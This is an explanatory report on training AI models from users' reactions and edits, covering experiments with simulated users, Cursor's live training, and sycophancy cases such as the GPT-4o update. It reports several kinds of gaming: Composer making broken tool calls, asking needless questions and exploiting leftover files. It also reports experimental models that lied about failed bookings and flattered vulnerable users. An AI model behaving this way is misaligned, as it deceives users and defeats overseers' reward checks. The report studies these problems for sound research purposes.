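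**The third version** first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good or bad. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite goodbyes and polite complaints for approval, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Because the test was stricter, it also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. Four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 that agents reached with the true score. The fifth collapsed after learning from one polite goodbye on the first night.

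By day 60, the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, about the level of agents that judged themselves, while agents with the true score still averaged 62. The runs declined even though only 2–10% of what they had learned from was failures. They were getting about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the agents with the true score. Too few lessons might explain the decline, but the agents with the first version had even fewer and mostly kept their gains for 14 days. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting an agent with the true score to two lessons a day, which nobody has done yet.

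The second and third versions are also harder to compare than they look from these numbers. Kongsilp built the third after seeing the second fail, and its labelling guide includes a thank-you message almost identical to one that had caused the failure, so the third version was bound to do well on that kind of message.

### Whether bad lessons caused the collapses

Across 97 runs, the agents that had learned from a larger share of failures tended to score lower on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites. It was −0.61 without the runs that used the true score. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures, so anything more it learns will come from failures.

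The first night gives cleaner evidence, because all the agents started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a feedback sense learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven finished between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 finished below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

These agents had at most six lessons on the first night, so one mistake could be most of what they learned. A company that trains on thousands of users at once would be less vulnerable to a single thank-you. But a larger batch only averages out random mistakes, and if many people are polite about failures, a batch of any size will have the same bias.

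The skill the agents learned and then lost was also very simple, roughly the habit of pressing "Buy Now". At the start, the agent bought something in only 19% of exam tasks, because it usually ran out of steps. After 14 days of training on the true score, it bought something in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. The agents that collapsed had mostly stopped buying. More complicated skills may not disappear so quickly.

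### When the user cannot see the result

In WebShop, the simulated users always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, can't see. The agents learned from airline and retail cases for 30 days, using the third version of the feedback sense.

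In about 80% of the lessons, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. The feedback sense interpreted these reactions correctly, since the customers were sincerely grateful. They didn't know that the agent had charged the wrong card or broken one of the company's rules. Interpreting reactions better can't reveal these errors, because the reactions contain no information about them.

Kongsilp also measured approval before any training. In retail, the feedback sense detected approval after 50% of completed tasks and 6% of failed ones, so approval multiplied the odds of success by about eight. In the airline cases, it detected approval after 6% of completed tasks and 30% of failed ones, so approval was evidence of failure. A likely reason is that the right response to some airline requests is to refuse, and few customers are pleased by a refusal.

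The larger agent's success rate fell over the month from 23% to 4% when it learned from customers' reactions and from 23% to 13% when it learned from true outcomes, so bad lessons weren't the only cause. The agents that learned from true outcomes got most of their lessons from airline cases and became worse at other tasks. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The gap was clearer on airline tasks alone, where the agents finished at 2% with customers' reactions and 35% with true outcomes.

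In real work, too, users notice only some errors. The programmer in our example knew that `load_table` was wrong because the program crashed. If the assistant's code had run smoothly but skipped every blank row in the spreadsheet, the programmer might have said thank you and closed the window. The security flaws that Baumann and colleagues counted are also errors that users can easily miss. A developer can put more weight on a reaction if the user was able to run the code, check the total or open the parcel. Otherwise, the developer needs other evidence, such as a test or a check of the database.

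### What simulated users and small models leave open

All of the users in these nightly experiments were simulated. When the WebShop agent bought nothing, Kongsilp's more lifelike user started with a 50% chance of giving up politely, which the program then adjusted for the user's personality. The number of collapses depends partly on that 50% figure, and the study doesn't measure how often real people give up politely. The WildChat logs don't show this either. Users there rarely praise anything, so false praise might be rare too, but the calculation requires the ratio of praise for successes to praise for failures, and the logs don't record which answers were right.

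Simulated users may be better at recognizing when a real person would want a correction than at expressing what that person wants. *TellOnce* (2026) compares a simulated user with five real researchers on 790 judgements about whether a coding agent needed correcting. The simulated user caught 95% of the cases in which the researcher wanted a correction, but its comments captured the researcher's preference in only 67%.

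The models were also tiny by current standards. Kongsilp didn't train any above 1.7 billion weights, and a larger one might judge its own work better. A model with 4 billion weights, which Kongsilp tested without training, did no better on the customer-service tasks than the 1.7-billion one. A much more capable model would also succeed more often from the start, which would make praise from equally polite users more reliable. That advantage would be smallest on the hardest tasks, where even a large model often fails and users are least able to tell.

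## Turning corrections into changed weights

After deciding which reactions to trust, a developer has to use them to change the model's weights. The product logs what the user did, software converts the log into a training signal, a training run adjusts the weights, engineers test the resulting checkpoint, and the company releases it. Researchers have concentrated on the training signal because developers can convert the same reaction into several signals. The other steps are mostly engineering, and Cursor's experience suggests that they take at least as much work.

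### Learning from the user's next message

A single score for the whole answer would discard most of what the programmer wrote about `read_table` replacing `load_table`. To use that information, Kleine Buening and colleagues run the answer through the model again with the user's next message added to the input, and measure which words become less likely.

This works because a language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate. In the first run, the input is the conversation up to the user's request. In the second, it also includes the follow-up, introduced as a future message that should guide the answer. Each token of the original answer then gets a score:

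score = log [ *p*(token given request and follow-up) / *p*(token given request) ]

Both probabilities also take into account the part of the answer that comes before the token.

Suppose that `load_table` is a single token with probability 0.6 in the first run and 0.1 in the second. Its score is ln(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, so training discourages it. A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 would score +0.69. A thumbs-down would also have penalized the bracket and file name after `load_table`, but here they would score close to zero because, once the answer contains the wrong function, they are about as likely with the complaint as without it.

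The training software calculates the small weight change that would make each token more likely, then multiplies that change by the token's score, so a negative score reverses it. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, on average, this is the same as moving all of the model's probabilities towards those from the second run. Over many answers, `read_table` should therefore become more likely and `load_table` less likely.

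The model is its own teacher here, which removes the need for a separate reward model but limits what it can learn. If it can't interpret a complaint, the two runs will be much the same and it will learn little. If it defers to a user who is wrong, it will learn the user's mistake.

Irrelevant follow-up messages seem to do little harm. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the scores were close to zero throughout. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative scores. That could be a useful lesson about work emails, but the first draft may have been what the user asked for before they changed their mind, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

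### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on WildFeedback, the filtered portion of WildChat. They started with about 20,000 conversations, dropped the roughly 6,000 without a follow-up, and got around 50,000 exchanges from the remaining 14,000. Older GPT models had written the answers, so the four models in the experiment learned from complaints about other models' answers.

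The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's, IFEval tests whether the model follows checkable instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The hard prompts are mathematics and coding problems from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that also has a creative-writing part.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
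|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, early version | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, later version | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the changes are gains, but many are under a point and could easily be noise. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, on AlpacaEval, and also the clearest loss, on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues think smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. That fits the difference between the two Qwen models, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

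Filtering the conversations helped. When trained on the same number of random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved less on AlpacaEval, reaching 50.7, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers was far worse, halving its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. This isn't surprising, since users had complained in more than half of the conversations.

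The same method can adapt a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the user's tastes reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. The model learned faster than Patel's remarks about the difficulty of learning from one person would suggest, but writing style is easy to learn, and few real people comment on 50 summaries. A model given the user's preferences in its input did about as well.

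Cursor has since used a similar method that doesn't involve users. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes coding sessions so long that one failed step among hundreds barely affects the final reward. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It then trains the model to behave without the hint as it would have behaved with it. The developer writes these hints for simulated tasks, so nobody has to work out what a user intended.

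### Three ways to learn from one edit

The programmer might fix the code without saying anything. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that an edit provides three kinds of training signal that researchers usually study separately.

The edited text can serve as a demonstration of a good answer. The developer trains the model to produce it when given the original request, without using the model's own draft.

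**A preference pair.** The user changed the draft *y* into *y′*, so presumably *y′* is better. A common method called direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to increase

log σ( β [ log(π(*y′*)/π₀(*y′*)) − log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) ] ),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly to hold the model to its starting point. The expression grows when training raises the edited text's probability relative to the draft's. It doesn't require the edited text to be perfect.

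The developer can turn a correction into a penalty by measuring how much the user changed. The developer then trains a second model to predict the penalty and uses reinforcement learning to reduce it. The amount of editing is a crude measure of how bad a mistake was. If the assistant wrote 40 tokens and the programmer replaced only `load_table`, the penalty is 1/40, or 0.025, even though the program crashed. The penalty would be much higher for code that ran perfectly if someone rewrote every comment in a different style.

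The best signal depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. Misra and colleagues assume that users tend to change worse answers into better ones, and that a user turns any given draft straight into the ideal answer with probability at least γ. They prove that the edited texts are then at most (1 − γ) times as far from the ideal as the drafts were. If γ is 0.2, a model that imitates the edits could still have 80% of its original error, and more edits of the same kind wouldn't remove it. Preference pairs avoid this problem because they only need to show the direction of improvement, but they have to cover the important differences between answers. Learning from how much users edit works best when that amount is simple to predict.

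### What happened when they combined the signals

Misra and colleagues tested these ideas on summaries and emails, using another language model to simulate the user. Each user had hidden preferences, such as "bullet points" or "brief". Thorough users edited a draft to meet all of their preferences, and partial users edited it to meet only some. The researchers trained the assistant, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, on 10,000 or 20,000 edits, then measured how much a thorough user changed in 200 new drafts.

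The table gives the average number of edits per token of the draft, so lower is better. The average can exceed 1 when the user adds a lot of text.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, partial users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
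| Both in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training on demonstrations worked much as the theory predicts. It nearly halved the editing of summaries when the training edits came from thorough users, and made almost no difference when they came from users who edited only partially. The results of training on preference pairs depended less on thoroughness, but for summaries, pairs from thorough users made the model worse than no training at all. Some of the models trained on preference pairs tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output.

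Combining the two signals in one training run worked very well for summaries but did little for emails from partial users. For the last row, the researchers kept all three trained models and chose between them for each new draft. The selection rule favored the model whose drafts users had edited least on average, while giving less-tried models extra chances. This method wasn't the best in any column but was always close, which would help a developer who doesn't know how thoroughly its users edit.

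Each result is an average of only three runs, and real people may not edit like a language model following a list of preferences. Misra and colleagues left out the cost-based method because it was hard to implement, so a third of the theory remains untested.

### Edits at Tencent

Echo, the Tencent system that learns from finished code, treats programmers' edits as demonstrations. According to Misra and colleagues' theory, this should work if programmers finish correcting the code, which Dong and colleagues argue they do.

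Tencent filters the data heavily. More than 10,000 people used the tool each day, making an average of 273 requests each, but the main training set had only 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's requests. Software removes code with invalid syntax, passwords or signs of malice. It also reduces the number of very short completions, such as a closing bracket, because the model can already produce them. It keeps some empty examples, where the right output is no suggestion. The best ratio at this scale was one empty example to ten others, and too many empty ones made the model less likely to suggest anything.

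Acceptance rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, but Tencent kept changing the system during that time, so the increase isn't a clean test of learning from edits. The results for users outside the company are more persuasive. Their acceptance rate was 25.0% with the model trained on ordinary data and 37.6% with Echo, and it was higher with Echo in every programming language listed. Dong and colleagues don't say whether they assigned users to the two models at random.

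The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company. That is a relative increase of only 9%, compared with 39% for acceptance. This may be because the model learned to make fewer or shorter suggestions, which would still spare programmers some interruptions. Dong and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, that finished code may be a quick workaround the programmer intends to fix later. If the programmer in our example had pinned the library to an old version to keep `load_table` working, Echo could have learned that workaround instead.

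### How Cursor trained Tab

Cursor's Tab model learns from acceptances and rejections, so it never needs to know the right answer. To raise the reward described earlier, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, the same kind of weight update that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, except that one reward applies to everything the model did:

change in weights ∝ average of [ reward × direction that makes the action more likely ]

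The actions include staying silent, so the model can learn when not to interrupt. An early version of GitHub's Copilot used a separate filter for this. According to Jain, an outside programmer found in 2022 that the filter scored each suggestion using 11 facts, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to change the model itself, since it already represents the code in much more detail than 11 facts can.

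GitHub has also adopted reinforcement learning to train its model that predicts a programmer's next edit. It had found that demonstrations can show a model what a good edit looks like but not what makes an edit bad. A large reasoning model assigns the rewards using written criteria, which staff update after studying the outputs. This training carries no risk for users, but it depends on how well the criteria represent what users want.

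Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit to users was fewer bad suggestions, which is worth having if bad suggestions distract people as much as Cursor believes.

### Why the data has to be fresh

The policy gradient formula averages over the *current* model's actions. Once an update changes the weights, the logged actions are those of an earlier model.

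Suppose the logs show that Tab interrupts too often, and an update makes it quieter. If Cursor then trained on the same logs again, the second update would make Tab quieter still, even if the first had been enough, because the logs would still show it interrupting too often. Only reactions to the new checkpoint, which researchers call on-policy data, can show whether to stop making Tab quieter.

Cursor therefore has to release a checkpoint before it can collect the data for the next update. When Jain wrote about Tab in September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting that data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles about 25 to 33 million in that time.

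Fresh answers seem to matter more for some methods than for others. Kleine Buening and colleagues had only old answers from other companies' models, which biases their calculation, yet most of their scores still went up. But they trained once on a fixed set of conversations, and a company that updates its model several times a day has more chances to overshoot.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer writes whole changes to a program, using tools to read files and run commands, so its work provides more to learn from but can also go wrong in more ways. Cursor first trains it on simulated tasks. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano explained that training on live reactions can't create a good model from scratch, because nobody would use a bad model long enough to improve it.

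According to Jackson and colleagues, each five-hour round of live training at Cursor turns billions of tokens from users' sessions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights, not just an adapter. Cursor releases the new checkpoint only if its tests show no significant decline. Most people react within an hour of seeing an edit, so nearly all the data can come from the current checkpoint.

One of the tests is CursorBench, a collection of problems from the company's engineers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that a typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and has a much shorter description. Other tests check for particular behaviors, such as editing files when the user only asked a question.

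Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but the first two are small. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates or margins of error. If 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied follow-ups, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to about 9.7%. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs around 150,000 users in each group to detect a difference that small reliably. Cursor may well have that many, but most companies that want to copy it don't.

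The first two measures are also close to what Cursor was presumably rewarding, so they don't show whether the code got better. People can keep code with serious faults, as Baumann and colleagues' finding about security flaws shows. A count of later bugs would be stronger evidence.

Simulated training seems to account for more of Composer's progress than live training does. Between versions 1.5 and 2, when Cursor changed the base model and greatly expanded simulated training, the CursorBench score rose from 44.2 to 61.3. The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. But Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of the infrastructure, called live training "the cherry on top" in Sequoia Capital's interview. Cassano hoped it would one day contribute more.

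Cursor published its account of the five-hour cycle in March 2026, and it is unclear whether users' reactions still update any of the company's models every few hours. SpaceX bought the company in August and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, was already promoting Grok 4.7 by early November.

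### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

The first involved **broken tool calls**. Composer has to write its requests to tools in a particular format. When it got the format wrong, Cursor's software threw the example away, so Composer avoided the penalty it would have received for failing the task with valid tool calls. It learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

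Suppose, for illustration, that success earns +1, failure −1 and a discarded example 0. If Composer has a probability *p* of succeeding, an honest attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average. That is below zero whenever *p* is under 50%, so on harder tasks Composer scores better by making a broken call and having the example discarded. Tab's reward has the same structure, with silence scoring 0, but there it had the effect Cursor wanted. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by counting broken calls as failures. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt scores better whenever it has any chance of success.

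The second hack was **needless clarifying questions**. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too many questions, and the proportion of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor's staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the proportion.

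### Whether users make reward hacking easier to catch

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

Cursor's own examples offer only limited support for this. People whose tasks ended in a broken tool call must have noticed that something went wrong, but Cursor's software had discarded those interactions, so their annoyance couldn't affect the reward. Monitoring exposed the second hack. A single clarifying question looks reasonable to the person who receives it, so the problem was visible only in statistics across many users.

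Cursor has also caught hacks without help from users. In some simulated tasks, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one, it worked out the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor discovered both hacks with automated monitoring. While training Composer 2, staff noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning in code comments and, at times, using no tool except the terminal. They added rewards to discourage such habits.

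Jackson and colleagues also say that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward captures what users want. This is true, but reward hacking occurs when the reward doesn't capture that.

A better argument for live training is that it removes the opportunities to cheat found in simulated tasks. Those tasks often contain accidental shortcuts, such as that leftover cache file, and Cassano says models can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and try tricks that work only there. Real work has no answer hidden by the people who set the task. But live training creates other opportunities to cheat in the software that records and scores users' behavior, where both of Composer's published hacks arose.

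So users probably help expose hacks that leave them obviously worse off, as long as their complaints affect the reward. They help much less when the damage is hidden, as with the skipped spreadsheet rows, or when they like the result.

### What the process costs

The first engineering burden is instrumentation, the software that records and interprets what users do. Even a simple rule for interpreting their actions involves judgement. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If someone reads a long suggestion for 11 seconds and then accepts it, it is still counted as rejected. Composer's broken tool calls show what can happen when such a rule is wrong.

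The second is the amount of data each update needs. In simulated training, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the software can reward the attempts that did better than the rest. A real user's request gets one attempt. If it fails, the developer can't tell whether the model did badly or the task was impossible, so they have to average over a very large batch of requests to learn anything useful.

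Live training also leaves expensive chips idle at times. Cassano described it as "pretty inefficient", because each update has to wait for people to react to the current checkpoint. In simulated training, Cursor can keep generating attempts while it updates the weights, and accepts slightly outdated data.

The company then has to deliver each checkpoint quickly. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights and takes up roughly a terabyte. Training changes the weights only slightly at each step, so Cursor sends its servers a compressed list of the differences, which it says takes up a few gigabytes. Each server then stops for about 30 seconds to load the differences. Cassano says live training uses the same system.

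Developers have to keep monitoring the model, because fixing one hack also changes which behaviors training rewards. Mistakes also do more harm in live training, where a real person is relying on the answer, than in a simulation, where a strange answer only wastes some computing time.

Longer tasks will make the five-hour cycle harder to maintain. If an agent works alone for most of a day, its user might judge the result only once. Jackson and colleagues expect such judgements to be rarer but clearer, because the user will be assessing finished work. Before that judgement arrives, though, a model on a five-hour cycle could have changed two or three times. Cassano expects that Cursor will have to slow its updates again.

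## When users approve of what harms them

A developer could interpret every reaction correctly and still train a model to do harm, because people sometimes prefer answers that are bad for them. The resulting fault is usually called sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Sycophancy differs from the problem with Kongsilp's shopping agents, because a flattered user may be sincerely pleased, while the shoppers who politely thanked those agents knew they had failed.

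### How much approval is too much

Developers usually combine user approval with other scores, so the damage depends on how much of the reward comes from approval. For example, a user might ask an assistant whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer would point out that the business plan leaves out the rent, while a flattering one would praise the user's instincts.

| Answer | Quality | Approval |
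|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If approval makes up a share *w* of the reward and quality makes up the rest, the frank answer's reward is 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*, or 0.9 − 0.4*w*. The flattering answer's reward is 0.6 + 0.3*w*, which is higher when *w* is above about 43%.

In general, the threshold is the gap in quality divided by the sum of the gaps in quality and approval. At 40% approval the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.72, and at 45% it loses by 0.72 to 0.735, so a small change to the recipe can reverse which answer training favours. The threshold also falls if the quality score misses the flaw. A grader that overlooked the missing rent might give the flattering answer 0.8, and that answer would then win once approval made up more than 20% of the reward.

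A developer can cross the threshold without changing the weight on quality. Suppose quality has a weight of 1 and approval 0.5, so approval makes up a third of the total. If the developer adds another signal that favours the same answers as approval, such as whether the user comes back the next day, and gives it a weight of 0.4, approval and the new signal together make up 47%.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

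The best-known real case involved GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

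The update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run without users, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), by Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that people in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

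The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it seemed too eager to validate users and keep them talking. But OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose to trust its numbers over its testers' impressions.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more worrying behaviour, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

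That version, from March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, more or less admitted this when he made the same complaint about the "last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

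It is less certain how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the flattery to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in public, saying that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, that each of the changes may have contributed once combined, and that memory sometimes made the effects worse. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the ratings, which would be the obvious way to find out.

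Users' favorable reactions, on average, helped convince OpenAI to go ahead with the release, but the company withdrew it within days because users complained. A rise in average approval doesn't prove that a model has improved.

The commercial pressure didn't go away either. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was less validating, and some users said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT sent staff a message saying that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linking to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some of its remaining users revolted, partly because they found its successor cold. Only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day, but Fortune estimated that this could be 100,000 people.

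### An earlier warning from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had produced a more extreme version of the problem on purpose. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, simulated users rated their conversations with it, and the researchers trained it towards the best-rated answers and away from the worst. They then repeated this with the new version. They tried four settings:

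- Users in a therapy-style chat wanted support for a destructive habit. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to say the booking had gone through.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree, however extreme the opinion.

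These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the model started out behaving almost entirely well.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users gave harmful encouragement poor ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognize those users from what they said about themselves and to encourage only them. We should expect this from a reward based on approval, because a model scores highest when it gives each group the advice that group prefers.

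Such a model is also hard to detect. The version trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because nothing in the tests resembled those users.

Williams and colleagues tried to fix this by having a second language model read the conversations and remove any it judged harmful from the training data, whatever the user thought of them. This veto often helped, but no version of it worked best in every setting. In the booking setting it stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The researchers also tried mixing in ordinary safety training data, which did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats even when it made up 75% of the data. It improved the model's scores on the standard tests, however,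 so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

No real person took part in the experiment, which is its obvious weakness. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful answers, and they concede that the setting about trying something harmful was unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how common such users are, but it does show what training on approval will do if they exist. The result is hard to dismiss because a small number of these users is enough to produce it. Williams and colleagues also expect the problem to be worse for models trained on one person's reactions. This is a difficulty for proposals like Gwern's guardian angel, since a vulnerable person's own model would have no majority of sensible users to learn from.

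### What people prefer in experiments

Experiments with real people have found milder versions of the same preference. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute in which a Reddit community had judged the narrator wrong, then read an AI's answer that either took the narrator's side or didn't. In another, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

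In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. These are stated intentions about fairly minor conflicts, so the effect on what people do could be smaller. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a longer version in Science under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

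It is less clear whether people want *more* flattery than ordinary chatbots already provide. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people chatted with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, against 33% expected by chance. But in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people's ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when the answers became sycophantic, and people didn't find the most flattering answers the warmest.

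Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They tested four versions of one OpenAI model. One was instructed to put accuracy first, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter strongly, while the fourth had no such instructions. Two hundred people each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions.

On a five-point scale, the accurate version averaged 3.66 for respect, while the strongly flattering version averaged 4.47. For satisfaction, the accurate version averaged 3.76, while the version without instructions averaged 4.41. But neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the version without instructions, which was already agreeable. On one test with two possible answers, it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time.

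The accurate version really was more reliable. In a separate test, an automated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The accurate version still finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one.

So people seem to punish frankness more consistently than they reward extra flattery. If that is right, training on approval would push a frank model towards ordinary agreeableness, but perhaps no further. GPT-4o evidently went further, and the people in the A/B test still liked it.

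Naveed and Fain also didn't separate agreement from tone, so people may have disliked the way the accurate version disagreed with them. The difference matters to developers because a model can learn to disagree kindly without becoming less accurate, but a kinder tone won't help if people mind the disagreement itself.

### Ratings from real conversations

Anthropic has compared harmful patterns in conversations with users' own ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude without reading them themselves. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning cases where Claude might leave someone with false beliefs, make a moral judgement for them, or take over a personal decision, for example by writing every message they sent to a partner. The most common severe cases, which involved false beliefs, occurred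 in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds.

Conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average when there were signs that the harm had already happened, such as users saying that they had sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. But where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they still believed it.

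This evidence shows only a correlation. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, users chose whether to give one, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier also made mistakes. Still, a developer who trained on those ratings would reward these conversations more than ordinary ones, whatever the reason people liked them.

### Waiting for the outcome

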